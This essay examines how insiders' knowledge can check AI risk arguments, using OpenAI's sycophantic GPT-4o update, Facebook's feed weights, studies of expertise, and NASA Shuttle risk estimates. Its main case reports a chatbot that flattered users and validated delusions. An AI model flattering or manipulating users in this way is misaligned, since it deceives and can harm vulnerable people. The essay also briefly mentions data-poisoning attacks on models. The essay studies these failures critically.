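# How speculative AI risk arguments get checked against practitioner knowledge of deployed systems

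## Threat models, practitioners and calibration

Many arguments about the dangers of AI concern systems that people already use, such as social media feeds, chatbots and software agents. Many of the people making these arguments have never built or run such a system. Practitioners who have can sometimes correct their mistakes, but a mistake can also become harder to correct when a practitioner supports it.

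For example, on October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states announced suits against OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Their many complaints included sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering its users and agreeing with them. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states infer from this sycophancy that the company is working to manipulate users, drive up engagement (measured user activity, such as clicks, likes, watch time or continued use) and build dependency. Nobody can settle this allegation by talking to the chatbot, because flattery reads the same whatever produced it. Somebody who worked on the model could answer the narrower question of whether OpenAI trained it to keep people coming back.

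In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general had asked much the same thing in a subpoena for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Part of the answer was already public. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people so much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a new reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

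So the company trained the model partly on approval, which is different from training it for continued use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. Engineers made many versions of the update, used intelligence and safety scores to narrow them to a handful, and tested those on some users. Four employees said that people preferred the winning version and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version flattered too much, but OpenAI released it.

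OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." That can be true alongside everything above, since neither a thumbs-up nor a return visit measures time spent. These accounts give little support to the bluntest version of the states' claim, that OpenAI trained the model for engagement, but considerable support to a similar claim, that OpenAI released a flattering model partly because people came back to it.

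### The terms

A threat model specifies which system or actor would cause a harm, by what mechanism, under what conditions and with what result. In computer security it has a stricter form, which Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, break into the attacker's knowledge (which data or model parameters the attacker has), capabilities (what the attacker can alter) and goal. An account this specific is easy to check against practice, and they did so by asking 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders can access. All six of the attacks that researchers study most turned out to be relevant, but the research often assumed that attackers had more access than companies give them. For example, if a company leaves 1% of its data within an attacker's reach, that is too little for most published poisoning attacks,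 which corrupt training data to make a model perform worse.

The alignment community uses "threat model" more loosely. That community here means the researchers and writers, many of them on the forums LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, who study how to make AI systems pursue intended goals. LessWrong's *Threat Models* page defines a threat model as "a story of how a particular risk (e.g. AI) plays out". Ideally, according to the page, which draws on the researcher Rohin Shah, it combines a development model, which explains how we get artificial general intelligence (roughly, a very powerful AI system), with a risk model, which explains how that system leads to catastrophe. In his slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah calls development models crucial if solutions are to apply to real systems, and adds that the field had no compelling examples yet. The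 development model is guesswork for a future system, but for a deployed system (one in real use by customers, the public or a company's own staff), somebody has a record of how it was built.

A speculative risk argument rests mainly on reasoning about incentives or capabilities and not yet on observed cases. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "speculative" more narrowly, for a risk whose true size may or may not be zero, where further observation could tell us which. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled whether it would. A 10% chance of nuclear war within ten years is not speculative in this sense, because further observation will not move it to 0% or 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor do count catastrophic misalignment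 as speculative, meaning that an advanced AI acts against its developers' intent with disastrous results. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that anyone can separate out such a category of risks and then give it low priority. That disagreement is about policy, and the asteroid example still fits many claims about deployed systems, except that a company often already has the measurements.

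A practitioner builds, runs, secures or investigates deployed systems for work. People who only use such systems don't count, and Grosse and colleagues did not send their questionnaire to people who said they worked only with something like ChatGPT. An insider is a practitioner who also has non-public knowledge of the system under discussion, so in the sycophancy dispute an engineer at a rival company is a practitioner but not an insider. Practitioners and insiders can still misjudge a system's wider effects, and sociologists have distinguished several kinds of expertise with that problem in mind.

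### Four premises

Most risk arguments about a deployed system come apart into four premises. In the sycophancy case they run roughly as follows.

1. The training premise covers how the builders made the system and what they trained it for. Here: OpenAI trained ChatGPT to keep its users coming back.
2. The mechanism premise covers how a system made in that way would do harm. Such training yields a chatbot that validates whatever a user brings to it, delusions included.
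3. The effect premise covers what happens to people or institutions. Some users become dependent or lose touch with reality who would otherwise have been fine.
4. The extrapolation premise carries the argument over to stronger systems. A more capable chatbot made in the same way would manipulate more people, and do it better.

People do take the last step in earnest. Idaho's complaint, quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the results of OpenAI's conduct and ChatGPT's features.

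An insider can look up the training premise, because the reward signals, their weights and the grounds for a release are recorded in code, documents and meeting notes. Outsiders and engineers have had a similar dispute over recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos each user sees, and there too an insider can look up the facts. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reconstructs the formula that Facebook introduced in 2018 to rank its feed. Facebook predicted how likely a user was to like, comment on or reshare each post, then added up the probabilities with weights that staff had set by hand. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. Outsiders know this because the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked the documents.

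Inside access helps less with the mechanism premise than one might expect, because insiders mostly see what their company has decided to measure. Facebook said the formula was meant to prioritize posts from friends and family. In 2019 the company realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. It left the weight on comments high, which Narayanan thinks probably continued to reward divisive posts. The engineers could see every weight but still misjudged the effects. Similarly, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and its other measurements looked good. The warning came from expert testers who thought the model "felt" slightly off.

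The effect premise is even harder to check. The standard tool is the A/B test, in which a company gives a change to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. This works well for quick effects on individuals, but it tends to miss slow effects because companies rarely run tests for long. When Facebook ran a long test, it found that extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Narayanan argues that the method can't measure harm to society as a whole, even in theory, because it assumes that each user's behavior is independent of everyone else's. If a feed damages an election, for example, the result affects the comparison group too.

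Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators at first searched ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. One of the first signs of trouble was a run of strange emails from users to the chief executive. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Outsiders could not have produced that estimate, but it does not show how many of those people would have been ill without the chatbot.

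Nobody can observe the extrapolation premise. Insiders may know an unreleased model or two, which helps somewhat, but a company can change its methods between models. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusions. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Readers, and even insiders who lived through the episode, could conclude either that companies fix such faults once they notice them or that the commercial pressure returns every time.

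### The arithmetic of a correction

*Threat Model Literature Review* says that one strength of a well-known argument about power-seeking AI is its breakdown into claims that must all hold, which helps people estimate probabilities and find where they disagree. Suppose an outsider gives each of the argument's four premises a probability of 0.8 and treats them as independent, so that learning one is true would not change the probabilities of the others. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41, so someone who finds every premise likely may still have to conclude that the argument as a whole is more likely to fail than to hold.

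Now an insider explains how the company really trained the system, and the outsider cuts the probability of the training premise to 0.2. The product falls to 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.10. If the insider had confirmed the premise instead, the product would have changed much less, rising only to 0.51 even with the premise at 1.0.

The 0.10 is the probability of only one route to the harm, and there may be others. Suppose the outsider accepts that OpenAI probably did not train for return visits, putting the probability that it did at 0.2, but thinks it 0.7 likely that the company chose between finished versions by return visits, which would have the same effect. If those two possibilities are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − (0.8 × 0.3), or 0.76. Multiplying by the other three premises gives 0.39, close to the original estimate, even though the insider was right about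 the training. The remedy does change, because a better reward signal does little good if the fault lies in how managers choose between versions.

Treating the premises as independent is a simplification. Strictly, each premise needs a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, and a single remark from an insider can change several of these probabilities. For example, if an engineer said "we stopped training for return visits because it made the model manipulative", the training premise would become less likely and the mechanism premise more likely.

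### Scoring confidence and weighing testimony

None of this shows whether the outsider's original 0.8 estimates were any good, which can only be judged over many arguments. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right, so claims held at 80% should be true about 80% of the time. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability of each claim and its outcome, counted as 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. A score of zero is perfect, and answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

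Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of ten claims about deployed systems, and six are true. The true claims contribute 0.01 each and the false ones 0.81 each, for an average Brier score of 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 0.5 throughout. If they had answered 0.6 throughout, the contributions would have been 0.16 and 0.36, and the average 0.24. That improvement requires only less confidence, not new knowledge. It is modest because someone who always says 0.6 and is right six times in ten is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a true claim from a false one. Answering 0.9 on the six true claims and 0.1 on the four false ones would score 0.01, but that takes the kind of information about particular systems that insiders have.

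How far an insider's word should move anyone follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the testimony = odds before × (probability of the testimony if the claim is true ÷ probability of the testimony if the claim is false)

A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, and testimony changes the odds only through this ratio. If a witness would have said the same thing whether or not the claim was true, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how senior the witness is.

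OpenAI's statement that it does not optimize for time spent is a fair test. It appeared in an announcement that ChatGPT would carry advertisements, where a company would be keen to offer such an assurance whether or not it was true. Suppose an outsider is 80% sure that OpenAI does optimize for time spent, and thinks the company would publish the denial with probability 0.9 if the suspicion is false and 0.6 if it is true, because a public lie carries legal risk. These numbers are invented but plausible. The likelihood ratio is two thirds, so the odds drop from 4 to about 2.7, and the outsider should now be 73% sure. The cut from 0.8 to 0.2 in the earlier example requires the odds to fall by a factor of sixteen. A line in a press announcement won't supply evidence that strong, though an engineer who could show the training code might.

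A company's admissions against its own interest are stronger evidence. OpenAI wrote that it launched a model despite its own testers' doubts and that this was "the wrong call". A company has little reason to write that unless something of the kind happened. If it would publish such an admission 20% of the time when it was true and 1% of the time when it was false, the likelihood ratio is 20, and a reader who began at even odds ends about 95% confident that it is true. An admission can still be partial. OpenAI's account lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests look at, but the report that users came back more often to the winning version came from four employees who spoke to the Times.

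Readers can multiply the likelihood ratios from several witnesses only if the witnesses are independent. Four employees who read the same dashboard provide little more evidence than one, and ten forum posts that repeat one engineer's remark provide no more than the remark itself. Readers who multiply anyway move toward entrenchment, in which a belief grows firmer or spreads without better evidence. A critic can become entrenched by treating each routine denial as further proof of guilt. A defender of the industry can do so by hearing that an insider has refuted the training premise and repeating this as a refutation of the whole worry, including routes to harm that don't depend on that premise.

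## What studies of expertise say about insiders' judgment

The engineers who set the weights in Facebook's feed knew every number in the formula and still misjudged what it would do. Insiders are reliable on some questions and much less so on others, and their job titles don't show which. Sociologists and psychologists have studied this problem for decades in other fields, including physics, firefighting, missile guidance and climate modelling. Applying their results to a feed or a chatbot takes some guesswork, but the results give reasons to trust insiders on one premise of an argument and doubt them on another.

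### Doing the work and talking about it

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, distinguish two kinds of specialist expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, while interactional expertise is fluency in its language and judgments without that ability. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024), in *Virtual diversity*, give technical managers and sports coaches as examples of interactional expertise. Such a manager can't carry out the practical procedures but can make sound technical judgments about them.

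In their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, Collins and Evans describe three lower levels of expertise that anyone who can read may reach. Beer-mat knowledge consists of facts that help in a quiz. Popular understanding comes from journalism and popular books, which pass on a field's main ideas but drop most of its doubts. Primary source knowledge comes from reading technical papers. This takes effort and feels like expertise, but the reader still doesn't know which papers specialists have stopped taking seriously. Collins has warned of this with the example of Thabo Mbeki, who as president of South Africa told parliament in 1999 that a large scientific literature described the HIV drug AZT as dangerous. The papers existed, but specialists by then saw in them no reason to withhold the drug from pregnant women with HIV, and a reader could not learn that from the papers themselves.

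The reader lacks tacit knowledge, which people pick up from others who have it and can't write down as rules. It includes a sense of whose results to discount and which step usually goes wrong. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) say that people can learn much of this without doing the work, because they think the way specialists talk already carries much of their tacit knowledge. A group needs its practices to develop a language, but an individual can learn the language from talk alone. In their example, only a society of people who sit would have much to say about chairs, but someone who had never been able to sit could grow up in that society and discuss chairs as well as anybody.

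The chair example comes from a debate in the mid-1990s about whether a computer would need a body to be intelligent. Collins coined the term "interactional expertise" a little later, for his own ability to talk physics. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and in 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Collins took his case from a disaffected LIGO scientist and claimed that the team had not learned enough about noise from its 40-metre prototype to build 4-kilometre detectors with confidence. Barish replied that the prototype could already measure movements of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, the level the big detectors needed. A gravitational wave stretches a longer arm by proportionally more, so the same precision over an arm 100 times as long gives 100 times the sensitivity. Barish said the rest was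 engineering. LIGO's first full-size detectors reached their planned sensitivity in 2005.

In many arguments about AI companies, an outsider likewise brings one insider's dissent to another insider. Collins's fluency let him put the dissident's case well enough to draw out a serious answer and then see how strong that answer was, though it didn't make him right.

### Testing fluency

Collins and Evans test interactional expertise with an imitation game similar to the Turing test. A judge who belongs to the group questions two hidden people, one a real member and the other a pretender, and tries to tell from their answers which is which. In their early experiments, colour-blind people generally passed as people with normal colour vision, having heard others talk about colour all their lives. People without perfect pitch generally failed to pass as people who have it, since few of them had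 spent much time around anyone with perfect pitch. Collins also took the test against a gravitational-wave physicist. Of nine physicists who compared the written answers, seven couldn't decide and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

Results like these led Collins and Evans to propose what they call the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that, in principle, someone with interactional expertise alone can match a full practitioner in any test that uses only language. They offer it as a bold conjecture for others to try to refute. They tried to refute it themselves in 2007 by testing blind people, and were surprised that even this did not reveal a limit. They also admit that the hypothesis is very hard to settle, because a pretender who fails may have had too little exposure to practitioners' talk, and one who passes may have benefited from some practical experience.

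In *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy (2014) argue that interactional expertise could open technical debates to people whom specialists now leave out, but that Collins and Evans measure it in an unnecessarily restrictive way. They want a broader account that recognizes several kinds of interactional expert and what each can offer. Collins and Evans reply that this risks an "interactional expertise lite", which people could invoke to claim a place in a technical debate without first showing that they know anything. They agree that some people are especially good at translating between communities and that it is reasonable to study this skill, but separately from whether someone has mastered the language.

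The stricter version seems more useful for judging claims about deployed systems, because people can fail it. But passing shows only that someone talks as the specialists do. If the specialists all miss something, someone who imitates them perfectly will miss it too.

### Where a well-read outsider stands

Somebody who has read the published papers on recommender systems, the leaked Facebook documents and a few engineering blogs has primary source knowledge of the field. That person may know less about a particular company's system, since the papers may describe methods that the company tried and abandoned. An engineer there can quickly fill this gap in conversation, for example by explaining that a famous paper never made it into the product, or that a model's predictions matter less than the rules that staff apply afterwards.

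Fluency in a specialist language takes much longer to acquire than individual facts do. A forum reply from a music-recommender engineer, for example, may correct one of a reader's errors but leave related ones in place, because the reader doesn't yet know enough to see what else depended on it. Long contact with practitioners should bring better judgment about which questions matter and which answers are evasive. Collins and Evans suggest that a person's command of a specialist language would fade or become distorted if they lost touch with the people doing the work, though they say this idea still needs testing. If it holds, it applies to former engineers and to forums where people discuss a technology mostly with one another.

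Expertise is also different from access. An engineer at a rival company has expertise but no access, while a lawyer who has read the subpoenaed files may know the weights but misinterpret them. Looking up a premise about training requires access, and noticing that the answer is incomplete usually requires expertise as well.

Practitioners can also be the outsiders. A feed engineer who makes claims about teenage depression probably has popular understanding of the subject, or primary source knowledge at best. Investigators at OpenAI who searched ChatGPT conversations for fraud but not for psychological distress might have searched differently if one of them had been fluent in psychiatry. Collins and colleagues propose that scientists take responsibility for learning the language of experienced people outside science whose knowledge bears on their work, and this proposal would suit practitioners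 too. One or two "ambassadors" can do this for a group. In most cases, Collins and colleagues prefer this to bringing every outside voice directly into the technical debate, which they think can make the debate worse and stop it from ever closing.

### When experience teaches

Long experience does not always produce good judgment. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked out when it does. Klein had studied fire commanders and others who make excellent decisions quickly, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how badly intuition can go wrong. They expected to disagree on many points but found that they mostly agreed.

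"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes skilled intuition as recognition: a cue in the situation brings back a memory, which supplies the answer. This works only if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the person has learned those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Fire commanders meet both conditions, as do nurses in neonatal intensive care, some of whom could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. People who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead do not, because nothing they can observe predicts the outcome well enough. In Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, highly educated experts were no better at long-term forecasting than untrained newspaper readers.

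One person can meet the conditions for some tasks and not for others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Skilled and unskilled intuitions feel the same to the person who has them. Confidence depends a good deal on how consistent the evidence is, so flimsy but repetitive evidence can make people very sure of themselves. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reviews research in which people who say they are 90% confident of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

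Larrick and Feiler add that experts can be hard to learn from. As a skill becomes automatic, people lose track of the steps, and experts' accounts of how they decide are often incomplete or wrong. An engineer may have sound judgment about a system but explain that judgment poorly, and an outsider who hears only the explanation could reasonably but mistakenly dismiss the judgment.

### What a feed engineer learns

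Engineers who work on a feed get some of the best feedback in any profession. They change a weight, run an A/B test, and see the effect on clicks and watch time within days. After a few hundred such tests they ought to have good instincts about short-term engagement, though even these have limits. Ron Kohavi and colleagues reported that only about a third of the ideas tested by teams at Microsoft improved their target measure. The engineers had presumably expected most of them to work, but they learn from the test within weeks when they are wrong.

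Engineers get no such correction when effects are slow. Even with a test like Facebook's year-long one on notifications, the result may come only after the engineer has changed teams. Changes in friendships, politics or mental health take longer still and have many other causes.

Rare disasters are also hard to learn from because an engineer can work for years without causing one, whereas a fire commander learns the same evening whether a roof held. Suppose an engineer makes 50 changes a year for six years, and one change in 1,000 causes serious harm. The chance of never having caused such harm is 0.999 to the power of 300, or 74%. So about three engineers in four could truthfully say they had never seen one of their changes do serious harm, but their testimony would be nearly useless as evidence about whether the danger was real.

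Feedback can also be prompt but misleading. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Robin Hogarth's example of an early 20th-century doctor who was proud of sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. The same problem occurs in a milder form with feeds. Users can click only on what a feed shows them, and engineers may take the clicks as proof of what users wanted.

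A close match between prediction and outcome can be just as misleading. During Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, the government's chief scientific adviser, David King, defended the wider culling of livestock by noting how closely the outbreak had then followed the modellers' predicted curve. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with a later review, which put the peak in new infections between 19 and 21 March and the peak in reported cases on 26 March, before the new measures had begun. The models may have been sound, but what looked to the modellers like a clear success came from an epidemic that was already declining.

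OpenAI set aside expert testers' doubts about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but under the theory those doubts deserved more weight. People who read chatbot replies all day get plenty of practice at telling one version from another, and Kahneman and Klein count the ability to sense that a case is abnormal among the signs of real expertise. The testers' judgment would have deserved much less weight if they had been predicting how many users would become delusional within a year.

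### The certainty trough

Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern what a person can learn, while Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied nuclear missile guidance, looked at how people's confidence in a technology varies with their closeness to it. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) calls it an oversimplification to expect that the people nearest to a technology will trust it most and that ignorant people will fear it.

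The idea of a "certainty trough" comes from Donald MacKenzie's interviews with guidance engineers, officers and officials for his 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy*. The people who produced the knowledge about missile accuracy knew its weak points. People who were committed to the missiles, and used the accuracy figures without producing them, were more certain. Further away were alienated critics, who had deep doubts, and supporters of rival weapons, such as the bomber general Curtis LeMay. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph that plots doubt against distance from the production of the knowledge.

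The missiles' makers had good reason for their doubts. The usual measure of accuracy is the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads should land. American engineers estimated it from flights over test ranges, such as the one that ends at Kwajalein in the Pacific, but in a war the missiles would have flown quite different paths. To apply the test figure to those paths, the engineers had to make assumptions about gravity, instruments and systematic error, which an officer who received the final number could easily forget.

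If the certainty trough holds for a chatbot, the people who train and test the model would have the most doubts about it. Product managers, sales staff and the businesses that build on it would have the fewest, and distant critics, including many in the alignment community, would have more again. Outsiders looking for an insider may well meet someone from the middle group, since talking to the public is often that person's job.

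Myanna Lahsen tested the pattern on climate modelling in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), using interviews and her observations of modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them. She found it too simple, because several sites contribute to a climate model and the same person may make one part and use another, which makes distance from "the" maker hard to define. She also rejected the assumption that makers judge their product best, because modellers were sometimes less able than certain users to identify their models' shortcomings.

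At the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, meteorologists who wanted to check climate models against real weather complained of a "fortress mentality". One told Lahsen that the developers had "built themselves into a shell into which external ideas do not enter". *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on Climate Audit, a blog hostile to much climate modelling, quotes the passage approvingly. The passage supports the blog less than it might seem to, because the people who saw the faults were trained meteorologists working close to the models, not distant sceptics.

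Her first objection fits AI companies well. Different groups may handle a chatbot's pretraining, later training, tone and release. Each group makes its own part and uses the rest, so the people who built the chatbot may give different answers about it. When OpenAI's tone team said that the new GPT-4o flattered too much, for example, it was judging a model that other teams had also shaped.

The foot-and-mouth study gives MacKenzie partial support. Christley and colleagues drew on 24 interviews with modellers, other scientists, officials and advisers. One user of the models was content to assume that "some sort of scientists have done some verification of it", as MacKenzie's trough would predict. Others wanted to know more about the uncertainties but lacked the technical skill to assess them, so they relied on the modellers' own account. If Lahsen is right about makers, that account may understate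 the uncertainties.

### Estimates and losses on the Space Shuttle

No nuclear war has tested how accurate the missiles were, so we can't tell whether the people with more doubt had better judgment. The Space Shuttle, however, has a record of outcomes. Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people aboard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ran from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher risks and managers the very low ones. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

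NASA lost two of its 135 Shuttle missions, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, or about 1 in 68. If the true risk on each flight had been 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of exactly two losses would have been about 24%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million. The record therefore favours the engineers' figure by a likelihood ratio of about 260,000. It can't show that 1 in 100 was exactly right, since two losses are compatible with any risk from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19, and NASA changed the Shuttle after each accident.

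The 24 safe shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster were very weak evidence that the risk was low. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 and nearly 100% if it is 1 in 100,000, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the managers' lower figure was about 1.3. Anyone reassured by those flights was treating weak evidence as strong, much like the feed engineer who is reassured by never having seen a disaster.

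Feynman described how NASA took warning signs as reassurance before the Challenger accident. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets by a third of its radius. An experiment had suggested that a seal would fail only if the damage went a full radius deep, so NASA spoke of a safety factor of three. But the designers had not expected any erosion, so its appearance meant they didn't understand what was happening. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the seals might fail in the cold. Managers at the company overruled them after NASA officials objected.

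The estimates for the Shuttle's main engines don't divide as neatly between managers and engineers. NASA's managers again put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers at its Marshall centre said 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, so the people closest to the hardware were more confident than NASA's own engineers. In 135 flights, no main engine destroyed a Shuttle, but one shut down early on the way to orbit because of faulty sensors. If that counts as a failure, the chance of at least one in 135 flights would be only about 1.3% at Rocketdyne's rate, compared with 36% at Marshall's. Rocketdyne's confidence is consistent with Lahsen's findings, although its engineers also had a product to defend.

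In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?*, Feynman recalls getting some of these numbers by asking three engineers and their manager at Marshall to write down, separately, the chance that an engine failure would keep a flight from being completed. The engineers wrote answers of around 1 in 200 or 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it, and when Feynman pressed him, he gave 1 in 100,000. If Feynman had asked in a meeting, he might have heard only the manager's answer. Formal expert elicitation, in which experts give probabilities under a fixed procedure, has some of the same advantages as asking for separate written answers.

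Feynman could think of two explanations for the managers' figure. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of its success to keep its funding, or the managers may have sincerely believed the number, which would mean that they and their engineers were hardly communicating. An outsider usually can't tell which explanation is true, and the reassurance is weak evidence in either case.

### Who speaks, and what they gain

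Even if every insider were honest and well informed, the ones outsiders hear from would not be a representative sample. Confidentiality agreements stop some people from talking. Others are free to talk but don't want to argue with strangers, or they fear losing their jobs.

Suppose 100 engineers work on a feed, of whom 60 think it is broadly harmless and 40 are worried. If 10% of the unworried engineers discuss it on a public forum but only 2% of the worried ones dare to, the expected numbers are 6 and 0.8, so about 88% of those posting will be reassuring. Now suppose a journalist looks for concerns, and 20% of the worried engineers agree to talk but only 2% of the others do. The expected numbers are then 8 and 1.2, so about 87% of those interviewed will be alarmed. Even if every engineer tells the truth, forum readers and newspaper readers could come away with opposite beliefs about the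 same office.

Adding witnesses doesn't remove selection bias if they were all selected in the same way. The New York Times investigation of ChatGPT drew on 40 or more current and former employees, which is far better than one, especially where they describe specific meetings and measurements, but it still includes only those who agreed to speak. Selection distorts the balance of opinion more than checkable facts, which is a reason to ask insiders what a system does before asking whether it is dangerous.

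Insiders may also gain from what they say. A current employee has a salary and perhaps shares that depend on the company's reputation. A former employee may have a lawsuit, a book or a new job at a safety organization, where alarm is more welcome. A company can profit from alarm about its own product, because calling a technology dangerous makes it sound powerful. The testimony may still be true, but these incentives lower its likelihood ratio because they raise the chance that the witness would have said the same thing if it were false.

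Scientists without much money at stake can also feel pressure to hide their doubts. "It's very dangerous to say you don't believe this model before you start", one disease modeller told Christley and colleagues, who found many modellers torn between admitting uncertainty and keeping officials' attention. What a modeller wrote could change with the audience. A scientific paper on foot-and-mouth reported that its model could in many cases predict exactly which farms would become infected. A report to a government department, completed the following year, said farm-level results were so uncertain that they were of limited use. The two documents shared an author, and someone who read only one of them would have had a poor idea of what that expert believed.

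The alignment community has its own filters. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA, and colleagues have studied it as an "epistemic culture", a community with its own vocabulary, key texts and claims to knowledge. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, summarize a talk in which Ahmed listed four practices that sustain it. Members meet on forums such as LessWrong and get career advice from organizations such as 80,000 Hours. They forecast AI progress, which also helps motivate research and attract recruits. They produce research, much of it at AI companies or at nonprofits with funding from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. They also hold prize competitions.

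Valenzuela and Harding call the community remarkably well organized but worry that its relative uniformity excludes other voices. Their worry has some basis, since moderators on the Alignment Forum decide who counts as expert enough to contribute, and recognition by peers is weak evidence of skill. Larrick and Feiler remark that an astrologer can reason consistently and even eloquently without any of the predictions coming true. A community that chooses its experts by how well they argue in its own terms could hold on to a mistaken threat model for years.

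However, the same description weakens the charge in two ways. First, much of the research comes from staff at companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the community includes insiders, although a researcher at one of these companies may know very little about another firm's video feed. Second, the community makes public forecasts that can be proved wrong, which few critics of the community, and few product teams, do. Ahmed herself suggested that researchers in AI ethics could learn from how the community organizes.

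Another argument presented at the workshop was one that practitioners could help to check. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that if a system optimizes a stand-in for what someone wants, and the stand-in leaves out some of the things that person values, then under mild assumptions the result eventually becomes arbitrarily bad for that person, because the system sacrifices what was left out. Hadfield-Menell extended this to groups of people whose concerns a recommender ignores, and used it to argue for including more kinds of people in AI development. The theorem is solid, but audience members asked how well it describes real systems, since it assumes that the things people value are independent of one another. A feed engineer could help to answer that by saying which measures rise and fall together, and which ones the company refuses to let a new version damage. Someone else would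 have to judge whether the things the company doesn't measure are the ones that matter.

### Predictions to test

Kahneman and Klein's conditions imply that insiders who correct outsiders should usually be right about how a system works and its short-run effects on engagement. But they should be no better than informed outsiders at judging how years of use affect people's politics or mental health. Experiments on ranking should therefore surprise both groups fairly often. If feed engineers predicted the long-term effects correctly, the theory would have failed in one of the cases where its guidance is clearest.

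Collins and Evans's work suggests that an outsider corrected once by a practitioner will drop that specific error but keep related ones, while people with long contact with practitioners will make fewer such errors to begin with. Researchers can check this, at least roughly, in records of forum arguments.

MacKenzie and Lahsen suggest different things about makers and users. If the certainty trough holds for AI, surveys should find that people who adopt or sell the systems are the most confident, and that both the people who train them and distant critics have more doubts. If Lahsen's modellers are typical, incident records should show that skilled users and testers outside the building team often noticed a fault before its makers did. Both could be true, because a maker can have many general doubts about a system and still miss the particular fault that a user runs into every day.

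Selection is the easiest of these effects to measure, provided someone gets access to a whole workforce. An anonymous survey of everyone on a team should find a different balance of worry and reassurance from that among the members who speak publicly. If the two matched closely at several companies, outsiders could rely on the engineers who post on forums much more than the arithmetic above implies.

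## Two corrections made on forums: a feed algorithm and a language model's training

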